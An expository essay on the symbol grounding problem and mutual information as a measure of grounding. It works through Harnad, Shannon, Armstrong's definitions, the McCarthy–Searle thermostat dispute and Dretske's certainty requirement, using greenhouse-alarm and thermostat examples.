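# Mutual information as a test of whether an internal symbol is grounded in the world

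## Symbols, the grounding problem and mutual information

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a state inside a system can mean something in its own right, and not only because people outside the system read it that way. For example, opening the door of an empty greenhouse might break an electric circuit and switch an alarm from "off" to "on". The owner takes "on" to mean that there is an intruder. But the owner could have given it a different meaning, and the wiring contains no definition of an intruder. The problem is to explain what about the alarm itself, if anything, would make "intruder" the right reading.

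One answer is statistical. The alarm is mostly on when somebody is in the greenhouse and mostly off when nobody is, so a person who knew only the state of the alarm could make a good guess about whether somebody was inside. Stuart Armstrong's *Syntax vs semantics* (2019), the source of the greenhouse example, points out that the guess can be wrong, because a burglar can climb in through a window or the wind can blow the door open. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had already proposed in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018) that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for a feature of the world when knowing the variable lets one predict the feature well. He suggested mutual information, a quantity from information theory, as one way to measure how good the prediction is. The philosopher Fred Dretske had used the underlying idea in 1981, when he based a theory of knowledge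 and meaning on the flow of information.

### Harnad's problem and his proposal

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His target was the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer program does. Under the strict definition he uses, a symbol system has tokens of arbitrary shape and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. People can consistently interpret the system's strings of tokens as descriptions of things, but the rules don't use that interpretation. It comes from the people who read the output, much as the meaning of a printed book comes from its readers.

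Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes using their first language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language and no source of information except the dictionary would look up one string of marks, find more marks, look those up in turn, and never find out what any of them stand for. Harnad thinks that this learner could not succeed, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position.

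Defenders of symbolic models usually replied that the symbols would get their meanings from connecting the system to the world "in the right way." Harnad thought this left nearly all of the problem unsolved. A large part of what a mind has to do is tell things apart, such as horses from everything that might be mistaken for a horse, and a theory that assigns this task to a peripheral device does not explain how it is done.

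Harnad's own proposal starts with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sense organs, such as the many shapes a horse makes on the retina. By laying one icon over another, a system can judge whether two inputs differ and by how much. It still cannot identify a horse, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. To do that, it needs a categorical representation, which is produced by a filter that keeps only the features of the icon that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and other things that resemble them. Some of these filters may be inborn, but a system would have to learn most of them. Harnad suggested neural networks, trained with feedback about the correct name, as a natural mechanism for this learning. The name "horse" then attaches to the output of the filter.

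Names grounded in this way can be combined to ground new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "horse and stripes" can define "zebra", and a person who had never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise one. Harnad argues that the rest of the vocabulary can, in principle, grow through such combinations.

The greenhouse alarm has something like a crude categorical representation, because its circuit keeps only one feature of everything that happens at the door. Harnad would not have said that this gives the representation a meaning. He thought the link between such a representation and its object was purely causal and not mysterious. But he held that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does, and that a set of category names is an inert list until a system can combine the names into propositions. His test for meaning had a formal part, that the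 system must meet the strict definition of a symbol system, and a behavioural part, that it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The statistical answer therefore applies only to the lower levels of his scheme, the iconic and categorical representations. It also uses "symbol" more loosely than he did, for any internal variable with the right correlation, whether or not that variable can combine with others into anything like a sentence.

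In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad describes work in which he and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions alone. It contained about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work. A learner has to get those words some other way, and Harnad thinks the only candidate is direct interaction with the world through senses and limbs. He therefore denies that a language model trained on text has any grounding. Its words depend on the people who wrote the text, as a dictionary's words depend on its lexicographers.

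Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also conclude that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They separate three things that people mean by grounding: contact with the world through perception and movement, a reliable channel of information from the world to the representation, and membership of a community whose members ask one another for reasons and hold one another to what they say. Mutual information is directly relevant to the second, and to the first only so far as perception is such a channel. It does not measure the third. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach the opposite verdict, arguing that at least some language models have internal representations with a meaning of their own.

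### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The mathematics comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where Claude Shannon set meaning aside on the first page. He wrote that messages often refer to things, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. The important fact for that problem is that the message is selected from a set of possible messages. A test of grounding that uses Shannon's quantities applies them to the meaning he excluded, so their success on telephone lines does not show that they work for meaning.

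A variable is anything that can take one of several values. Two variables matter in the greenhouse. The external variable x is the state of the greenhouse, with the values "intruder" and "no intruder". The internal variable X is the state of the alarm, "on" or "off". A joint distribution assigns a probability to every pair of values. Here there are four pairs, and their probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a single value, such as "on", is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs that contain it.

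Entropy is the average uncertainty about the value of a variable. If p(i) is the probability that x has the value i, then

H(x) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

with the sum running over all the values. The logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a given number of values, entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest demands: the measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely values, and it should give the same total when one splits a choice into two successive choices.

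Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about x that remains once X is known. One works out the entropy of x separately for each state of the alarm and then takes the average, weighting each state by how often it occurs. With p(i, j) for the probability that x has the value i and X the value j, and p(i|j) for the probability of i given j,

H(x|X) = −Σ p(i, j) log₂ p(i|j)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities, the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about x:

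I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is at most H(x), which it equals when the state of the alarm determines the state of the greenhouse.

### The alarm in numbers

Suppose an intruder is in the greenhouse on half of all nights, and the alarm is in the wrong state 5% of the time, whether or not anyone is inside. The joint distribution is then as follows.

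| | Intruder | No intruder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Alarm off | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

Before anyone looks at the alarm, the two states of the greenhouse are equally likely, so H(x) is 1 bit. Now let the alarm be on. The probability of an intruder rises to 0.475/0.5, or 0.95, and the entropy that remains is

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.

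When the alarm is off, the probability of an intruder is 0.05 and the sum comes out the same. The average over the two states, H(x|X), is therefore also 0.286 bits, and

I(X;x) ≈ 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits,

or about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

An error rate of 5% has removed 29% of the information, which seems too much. Shannon gives a similar example, in which a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It transmits information at 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 found by subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. An observer who could see both ends would have to send another 81 bits a second to identify them. Shannon also considers the case where the received digits have nothing to do with those sent. About half would still be correct by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, even though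 the channel transmits no information. Similarly, an alarm that is right on half of all nights in this greenhouse carries no information about intruders.

### Symmetry, relabelling and probability

Mutual information is symmetric. The formula above starts from the uncertainty about the greenhouse and subtracts what remains when the alarm's state is known, but starting from the alarm gives the same result, and so does a version that treats the two alike:

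I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X) = H(X) − H(X|x) = H(x) + H(X) − H(x,X)

Here H(x,X) is the entropy of the pair, which is 1.286 bits for the table above, and 1 + 1 − 1.286 again gives 0.714. The presence of an intruder carries exactly as much information about the alarm as the alarm carries about the intruder, yet nobody would call the intruder a symbol for the alarm. Using smoke and fire as his example, Cameron Yetman notes in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that this symmetry would be a problem if representing something were only a matter of carrying information about it. He avoids the problem by adding conditions on how a system uses the information. Armstrong's definition sets the direction more simply, by stipulating that the symbol is the variable inside the agent.

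Relabelling the states also leaves the measure unchanged, because the formulas use only the probabilities of the values, not their names. If an electrician crosses two wires, so that the alarm is silent when it used to ring and rings when it used to be silent, the rows of the table swap places and the result is still 0.71 bits. The same holds for any recoding that never merges two states into one, since anyone who knows the recoding can reverse it. An investigator can therefore measure how strongly an unfamiliar internal state is related to the world before anyone has worked out its code. However, the result doesn't show which state goes with "intruder". An alarm that was wrong every night would score a full bit, which is a problem for any account of error.

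Finally, mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single event. Suppose the same alarm, with its internal workings and 5% error rate unchanged, is moved to a greenhouse where an intruder turns up on one night in a hundred. The initial uncertainty about x is now only 0.081 bits, and the alarm removes 0.037 of them on average, less than half. When the alarm rings, the probability of an intruder is about 16%, so an observer who hears it becomes less certain whether anyone is there, and the uncertainty rises from 0.081 to 0.64 bits. The alarm still reduces uncertainty on average because on the far more common silent nights the observer becomes surer that nobody is there.

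Mutual information is therefore not defined for a single night on which the alarm rings and a thief is in the greenhouse. One can calculate a figure for that pair of events, the logarithm of how many times more likely the ring makes an intruder, and mutual information is the average of such figures over all the pairs. But for physically the same event, the figure is 0.93 bits in the greenhouse where intruders come every other night and 4.0 bits in the one where they are rare. To say how much information the alarm carries, somebody has to watch it over many nights or assume the probabilities, and has to decide which nights to count.

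## A definition of a grounded symbol, relative to a set of environments

Armstrong defines a grounded symbol in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. A variable X within an agent A is a symbol for a variable x, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E. The definition thus makes explicit which environments count. He offers it as a "derisively simple" solution to the grounding problem.

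### The parts of the definition

The agent can be anything with an internal state that varies. Armstrong applies the definition to a thermostat, a human being and an imaginary robot, where X is a current, a feeling and a considered estimate, respectively. The definition does not depend on how X came to vary as it does.

Someone has to supply the external variable x, because the definition only tests proposed pairings. x must also have a definite value. Armstrong contrasts temperature, which has a precise definition, with "natural" and "good", which are looser concepts. He thinks "natural" has no clear meaning outside a very narrow set of environments, so an agent whose internal variable stops tracking naturalness elsewhere has not failed to understand anything. "Good", applied to humans, stays coherent across a much wider range, since we can call a person good if they score highly on most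 of a set of traits such as kindness, loyalty and consideration. Applying it to agents of any kind requires choosing between a narrower, sharper concept and a broad one that keeps as many of the usual associations as possible. Armstrong advises checking that x is unambiguous in an unusual environment before blaming an agent for getting it wrong there.

The "one" who does the predicting is an unnamed observer who knows X and wants to predict x. The agent itself need not be able to predict anything. A thermostat passes if somebody could work out the room's temperature from the thermostat's state. Armstrong sets no threshold for predicting "well", but he suggests low conditional entropy, H(x|X), as an alternative to high mutual information.

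He includes E because of how people argue about understanding. Someone who claims that X is a symbol for x nearly always has an example in which the two occur together. An opponent then finds another environment in which they don't, and concludes that the agent never had a "genuine" understanding of x. In practice, people show a lack of understanding by pointing to an error, and whether an agent errs is an empirical matter. Once both parties name their environments, they may find that they agree, since X can be a symbol for x in the first set of environments but not in the second.

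To calculate mutual information over a set of environments, we also have to decide how often each environment occurs and whether to pool them or calculate over each one separately. These choices can change whether a symbol counts as grounded. Suppose E consists of two equally common buildings whose rooms are warm half the time, and the thermostat in the second building is wired backwards, so that a high current indicates a warm room in the first building and a cold room in the second. Within each building, the current carries one bit of information about whether the room is warm. But if we pool the buildings without recording which one the current comes from, the mutual information is zero, because a high current is as likely in a cold room as in a warm one. Armstrong does not choose between these calculations, but his examples fit the pooled one better, since he treats a change of wire as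 destroying the correlation.

### Temperature in five sets of environments

Armstrong's worked example is temperature. The external variable x is the average temperature around the agent, and he compares it with four internal variables. The first is the current that reaches a thermostat along a wire from a thermometer. The second is a person's feeling that it is hot here. The third is the estimate of a person who badly wants to report the right temperature and can use thermometers and similar tools. The fourth belongs to an idealised superintelligent robot with the same aim. Armstrong later judged temperature a poor choice, because people do not sense it finely, and replaced the example with the greenhouse in *Syntax vs semantics*.

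The feeling of heat predicts x badly in nearly any set of environments. It discriminates poorly between temperatures, and a fever, a chill, a fit of anger or a walk in from the cold can distort it. A definition that grounds symbols in prediction therefore rates it poorly. Armstrong includes the feeling because the concept of temperature began with it. On his account, people first had the feeling in ordinary surroundings, and temperature was a narrow extension of it that matched the original rather badly but turned out to have a rigorous definition.

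For the other three variables, Armstrong widens the environments step by step.

| Environments | Thermostat | Motivated person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₀: a laboratory | tracks x | tracks x | tracks x |
| E₁: typical circumstances | sometimes fails | tracks x | tracks x, probably more precisely |
| E₂: a rather stupid adversary | fails | generally tracks x | tracks x |
| E₃: a very intelligent adversary | fails | fails | tracks x |
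| E₄: every possible environment | fails | fails | fails in some |

In E₁, somebody may leave the thermostat's thermometer in the sun. A person or a robot in charge of the thermometer would move it into the shade, but the thermostat cannot detect that anything is wrong. Its internal variable still follows the current in the wire very closely. "Measuring temperature" and "measuring current" described the thermostat equally well in the laboratory, but Armstrong concludes that "measuring current" is the much better description in E₁.

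In E₃ the adversary is clever enough to fool the person, but not the robot. Armstrong is unsure whether this shows that human beings do not understand temperature. He hesitates because somebody could perhaps give the person the right information, and the person would then correct the estimate, whereas no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. As the adversary became more intelligent, people would find it harder even to follow an explanation of the tricks, and he thinks that at that point they might truly not understand temperature. It is reasonable to care about whether someone could recover, but the definition does not include it. Mutual information within E₃ is equally low for a person who could recover and a thermostat that could not. Distinguishing them would require another set of environments, in which somebody supplies the missing information.

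The robot fails in E₄ because it is a computable agent. Armstrong expects some version of the "no free lunch" theorems to apply. These theorems show that no single method of prediction does well in every possible world. If E included every environment, nothing would be a symbol for anything, so whoever applies the definition has to restrict E.

The entries in the table are all Armstrong's expectations, not measurements, and they depend on how much weight the awkward cases get. If a room is warm or cool equally often, and mishaps of every kind, in both directions, make the thermostat wrong one time in a hundred, its state still carries 0.92 of the possible 1 bit of information about whether the room is warm or cool. That is a very high score for a device that Armstrong describes as not really measuring temperature. His judgement makes sense only if the sunlit thermometer gets more weight than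 its frequency would give it, or if the question is what the thermostat's state follows most closely rather than how well it predicts the temperature.

### Where the two measures come apart

Armstrong mentions high mutual information and low conditional entropy as if either would do. Since I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X), once x and the probabilities are fixed, a lower conditional entropy always means a higher mutual information, so the two measures rank candidate internal variables in the same order. They can disagree when H(x) changes, as it does when one compares different external variables or, more of a problem for this definition, different sets of environments.

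The laboratory is a good place to see the problem. Suppose its air conditioning is so reliable that the room is at 20°C on 999 readings out of 1,000 and at 21°C on the other one. The uncertainty about the temperature, before anyone consults an instrument, is

H(x) = −(0.999 log₂ 0.999 + 0.001 log₂ 0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits.

Now suppose the instrument is a broken dial whose needle has rusted in place at 20. Its state never changes, so knowing it removes no uncertainty. H(x|X) is still 0.011 bits, and I(X;x) is zero, the lowest possible value. Judged by conditional entropy alone, the dial would still rank well above the greenhouse alarm that was wrong 5% of the time, which left 0.286 bits, about 25 times as much.

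The words "predict well" do not settle which verdict is right. Anyone who trusts the rusted dial predicts well, since they will be correct 99.9% of the time, but they would be correct just as often without it. Armstrong's condition is that *knowing X allows* the prediction, which is most naturally read as requiring X to contribute something, and this favours mutual information.

Mutual information has the opposite weakness, because it can be higher for one symbol than another just because the variable it tracks has more entropy. Suppose the outdoor temperature has 64 equally likely values, so that H(x) is 6 bits, and a coarse thermometer narrows it down to a band of four. The thermometer carries 4 bits and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Now suppose intruders enter a greenhouse on half of all nights, at random, and a burglar alarm detects them without error. The alarm carries only 1 bit, a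 quarter as much as the thermometer, even though it leaves no uncertainty about whether there is an intruder.

Dividing I(X;x) by H(x) gives the share of the initial uncertainty that X removes, which is a more sensible measure than I(X;x) alone. The alarm scores 100%, the thermometer 67% and the rusted dial zero. The share still depends on the environment as well as the instrument. The alarm with the 5% error rate removes 71% of the uncertainty in a greenhouse with an intruder every other night, but 46% in one with an intruder every hundredth night. If x never varies, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is the right result, because we can't test whether something registers temperature in a laboratory where the temperature never changes.

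### McCarthy and Searle on thermostats

Armstrong's thermostat example goes back to a dispute between the computer scientist John McCarthy and a philosopher. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that crediting a machine with a belief is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He used a thermostat as his simplest case, "partly as a provocation". It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He credits it with no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

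McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats for practical reasons. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat had a mistaken belief about the water. In fact a valve had stuck, and neither thermostat had a mistaken belief. He would also say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because thinking of it that way helps one repair it. But he saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold". The sentence "the room is too cold" and its structure belong to the language of the people describing the thermostat.

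McCarthy's test for ascribing beliefs is broader than Armstrong's test for symbols. McCarthy wanted the beliefs to be reasonably consistent, to change with observation, and to explain what the machine does in pursuit of its goals, but he did not require them to be true. He also wanted to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, so that a stone would have none. Armstrong's definition leaves out goals and behaviour and relies on a correlation between the internal state and the world.

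John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that these facts are counterexamples to any theory that implies otherwise. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, but he explained why it mattered. Some researchers held that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, a position he called strong AI. If strong AI also implied that thermostats have beliefs, then minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

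McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system, and that thermostats sometimes qualify. A child can grasp at once that holding a candle under a thermostat will "fool it" into turning off the furnace. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with no members or one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

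In his main argument, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he cannot read and an English rulebook for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's, though he understands none of it. Since he is doing everything a computer running the program would do, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Researchers are still "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

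The reply that bears on grounding, which Searle called the robot reply, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that this fits causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of the causal connections between them. Searle noted that the reply gives up the claim that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes and understands nothing. He concluded that the robot has no mental states about anything and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program.

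### Armstrong's diagnosis and Searle's likely rejoinder

Armstrong thinks this dispute has been about the wrong question. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* explains Searle's denial that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature by the poor correlation between the thermostat's internal variables and temperature in general environments. The disagreement then becomes factual. McCarthy is right about an ordinary living room, but Searle is right about a wider range of conditions, and one could measure the conditions under which the correlation fails.

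This is hard to accept as an account of Searle's reasons. He did not object that thermostats make mistakes, and his answer to the robot reply works just as well without mistakes. Suppose the robot's camera is perfect, so that each symbol arriving in the room corresponds to exactly one kind of object in front of the robot, whichever environments are included. The mutual information between the symbols and the objects is then as high as it can be. The symbols are grounded by Armstrong's definition, but the man in the room still has no idea what they mean. Searle would very likely say that Armstrong has described a good measuring instrument and left out everything that makes something a belief.

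Searle also objected that the information in the Chinese room is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters", who could equally treat the input and output of his stomach as information if they liked. The stomach is an awkward case for Armstrong because its state depends on what its owner has eaten. An observer could predict lunch from it fairly well, so the definition makes it a symbol for lunch. Yet the objection is weaker against a statistical criterion than against the programs Searle had in mind. Interpreters can read a program's symbols as being about restaurants or about chess, and nothing in the program rules out either reading. But they can't make the greenhouse alarm correlate with the price of wheat by deciding that it does. Once x, E and the frequency of each environment are fixed, whether the correlation exists doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle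 is still partly right, because observers choose x and E.

Armstrong and Searle are therefore answering different questions. Armstrong's definition lets us establish that an internal state is a reliable guide to something, and over what range, while Searle wanted to know whether anybody understands. J. H. van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, agrees with Searle that sensors connect a robot's symbols causally to the world, but that this connection alone does not make a symbol *about* anything in the way human symbols are. On that view, Harnad's proposal to attach names to sensory categories is close to the robot reply and has the same difficulty.

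In a 2003 encyclopedia article, Harnad defined grounding as the capacity to pick out the things one's symbols refer to, that is, to detect, identify and act on them without relying on anyone else's interpretation. This demands more than a correlation. He held that grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. A robot might live among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from a human being, and still mean nothing by its symbols because there is "no one home."

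Harnad developed this idea in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center. He argued that meaning is partly know-how and partly what it feels like to have that know-how. Somebody who says "I've lost a pound" may mean money or weight. Harnad thinks that meaning one feels different from meaning the other, and that this difference is more than a difference in what the speaker does or is disposed to do. He admits that most philosophers disagree. One reader, Judith Economos, replied that wondering whether it will rain next Thursday does not feel like anything, and so does not feel different from wondering about Wednesday, yet she knows which day she wondered about. Harnad asked what her knowledge could consist of if she did not feel it.

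The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar split over Searle, who came to link understanding closely to consciousness. Someone who rejects that link can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, or that a robot might be as aware as a dog without understanding a word of English. Mutual information cannot settle the disagreement, because it can be calculated without knowing whether the system feels anything. Harnad thinks no other test could settle it either. In a discussion on Consciousness Online (2011), he wrote that a system without feeling is unlikely to match the full range of human capacities, but that nobody will ever explain why, or know whether this is true except by being the robot. If he is right, a test for grounding is no worse for ignoring feeling, as long as nobody presents it as a complete test for meaning.

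A reader of Armstrong's post raised a different objection, that using variables as the basic unit assumes the gap between symbols and meaning is already bridged. In the reader's example, a child understands cups by using them long before it has a word for one. The word, which could just as well be "broindogoing", attaches to a meaning the child already has, so starting from a variable X skips the interesting part, which is how that meaning forms.

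Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding, because X need not be a word or anything like one. If handling cups changes a child's brain so that some pattern of activity occurs when a cup is near, that pattern is a variable and the definition applies to it. The objection is stronger against x, because before an observer can ask whether the pattern predicts cups, someone must already have the concept of a cup and be able to say when one is present. Another commenter similarly complained that Armstrong had assumed an ontology, a division of the world into kinds of things. Armstrong acknowledged that he had taken the internal variables as given and had not explained how to find them in an agent's brain or program. The definition tests whether a known state matches a known feature, and does not cover how an agent comes to divide up the world.

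### The revision of 2020

Two years later, in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) proposed a version of the definition with no external variable. He argued that an agent can use the concept "human being" even if the world contains no sharp boundary between human beings and everything else. Human beings are very hard to define in terms of physics, and nobody who uses the concept relies on such a definition. For two agents to communicate, the second only needs to understand roughly what the first means.

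The new definition therefore compares two agents. Each has a set of features, which are the variables it uses to describe things, and a private history of inputs and outputs, which it uses to work out the features' values. Agent B wants to know whether a feature of agent A is grounded. B cannot look inside A, so it estimates the feature's value. It considers the ways A might connect its history with its features, the beliefs A might have about how features go together, and the histories A might have had. For each combination, B works out what value A's feature would take, and it averages the results, weighted by how probable it thinks each combination is.

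Write f_A* for A's feature as B estimates it, f_B for a feature of B's own, and Q_B(… | h) for the probability that B assigns after a history h. B considers A's feature perfectly grounded if B has some feature f_B such that

Q_B(f_A* = n | h) = Q_B(f_B = n | h)

for every value n and every history h that B might have.

Armstrong's example is the number of people in a room. Suppose A is inside and B is in the corridor, and B thinks there is a 40% chance that the room holds three people. If B trusts A to count correctly, B will also think there is a 40% chance that A's symbol has the value three, so the two probabilities match. Suppose instead that A has left, and B goes in and counts three people. B's probability that the room holds three people rises to 1. But people may have come or gone since A was there, so B's probability that A's symbol has the value three stays well below 1, and the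 condition fails. Perfect grounding would require B always to regard A's estimate as better than its own, which Armstrong considers far too strong for general use.

The remaining case is imperfect grounding, in which B trusts A's symbol in some circumstances and not in others. B might know that A would miscount if the light were poor and one of the figures in the room were a convincing human-like robot. Working out such things is a "messy empirical process" of judging another agent's knowledge, honesty and accuracy, which people do all the time. Armstrong therefore asks what A's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded. The contexts have the same role that E had in 2018.

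The formal condition compares only probabilities, so on its own it can hold for two unrelated features. Suppose A's symbol records how one coin landed, f_B is how another coin landed, and no history that B could have would reveal anything about either. B then gives heads a probability of one half on both sides of the equation in every history, so the condition holds even though the mutual information between the coins is zero. The condition fails if one of B's possible histories includes seeing one coin and not the other, so how strict the definition is depends on what B could observe.

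The definition also allows a symbol to be grounded when A does not have it. Armstrong imagines that A feels fear and disgust together whenever it gets cold, and at no other time. A has a symbol for each feeling, but its model of the world has no feature for the combination. B, modelling A from outside, treats the combination as a single feature called "cold" and uses it to predict the temperature correctly, so B finds A's "cold" well grounded. In the extreme case, Armstrong says, B could be wrong about everything inside A and still find A's symbols perfectly grounded.

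An invented example shows how two emotions together can determine whether A is cold when neither does alone. Suppose four situations are equally likely: A is cold and feels both fear and disgust, A feels only fear, A feels only disgust, or A feels neither. The uncertainty about whether A is cold is 0.81 bits. Knowing about either emotion alone removes 0.31 bits, while knowing about both removes all 0.81. The information about cold is in A, and an observer can use it, but no single variable that A has contains all of it. The 2018 definition would give the same result if we counted the pair of emotions as one variable X "within" the agent, and it has no rule against doing so.

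The revision makes B's judgement the standard, which brings it closer to McCarthy's view that beliefs are something an observer ascribes to a machine because it helps. It is also open to Searle's complaint about the eye of the beholder, which the 2018 version partly avoided. If A's and B's thermometers both read five degrees too high, B will find A's symbol for temperature well grounded and will find fault with a third agent whose thermometer is accurate. Armstrong expects language to keep such judgements roughly in line among humans, because people have to understand "Run, tiger!" immediately and in the same way, and they build many of their internal concepts out of the words they share. He expects this shared understanding to hold in typical environments, a restriction of the same kind as E.

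## How grounding comes in degrees

The definition in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* requires an internal variable to predict a feature of the world well, but sets no standard for "well". The strictest standard would require the variable to make the feature certain. Dretske adopted this standard in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), and later philosophers have tried to relax it while keeping the rest of his idea.

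### Why Dretske required certainty

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) defines a signal r as carrying the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol left is 1. Because the definition depends on k, the same signal can carry more information for one receiver than for another. Suppose two chess players learn that a knight is not on a certain square. If one of them knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached, that player can conclude that the knight is on the remaining square. The other player, who doesn't know this, learns only that the knight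 is not on the first square.

The first of Dretske's three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 concerns conjunctions. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that s is both, since the probability of both could be below 0.9.

The second reason is what he calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows what was on the original page. Any standard below 1 breaks this principle, because small losses at each link add up.

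The greenhouse alarm shows how quickly information is lost along a chain of links. Its state was wrong on 5% of nights, and it carried 0.71 bits about whether an intruder was inside. Suppose the alarm switches a lamp in the owner's house, and the lamp is wrong about the alarm 5% of the time, at random. The lamp is wrong about the greenhouse when exactly one of the two links fails, which happens on 9.5% of nights, so it carries only 0.55 bits about intruders. After ten such links, the error rate is 33% and 0.09 bits remain. If we required 0.6 bits for grounding, the lamp would be a symbol for the alarm and the alarm would be a symbol for the intruder, but the lamp would not be a symbol for the intruder.

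Dretske's third reason is that no lower standard would preserve the tie between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from the odds alone that the ball is red, so he sees no reason to say you have the information that it is red. Likewise, you can't know before a lottery draw that your ticket will lose, even if there are a million tickets or more.

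Dretske would also have objected to using mutual information to measure content, because it is an average over all the signals a source might send, and he thought only particular signals have content. You can average the amount of information in two messages, but there is no average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married.

### The trouble with real signals

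The philosopher Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, replied that Dretske's condition holds only in the simplest cases. A reviewer had illustrated the condition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that a source has emitted an alpha ray. Suppes called this example artificial because no counter in a complicated experiment is 100% efficient. Physicists expect some false alarms and misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. Measurements of continuous quantities fit Dretske's condition even less well, since physicists have reported them with standard errors since about the middle of the nineteenth century. Dretske had written that an attendant who consults the gauge on a boiler knows the pressure, but Suppes thought the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads.

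Suppes was untroubled by the first two of Dretske's reasons. Two claims together can be less certain than either alone, which is an ordinary fact about probability. Information also decays as people pass it along a chain, and he thought that this is "exactly what we expect in the real world". Both replies seem right. They don't answer the third reason, but that reason is about knowledge. Perhaps nobody knows there is an intruder when the alarm is right 95% of the time. The state of the alarm is still connected to the presence of intruders, and a theory of grounding has to describe that connection.

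Dretske had anticipated the worry that nothing would meet his condition. He answered that we always calculate probabilities against a background of things we treat as fixed, which he called channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with the wires. If we counted every such possibility, everything would be noise, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted dust and molecules as things in it. We therefore give these possibilities a probability of zero when we work out what the voltmeter's needle indicates. Dretske admitted an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to treat as fixed, but he found the same element in our ordinary concept of knowledge.

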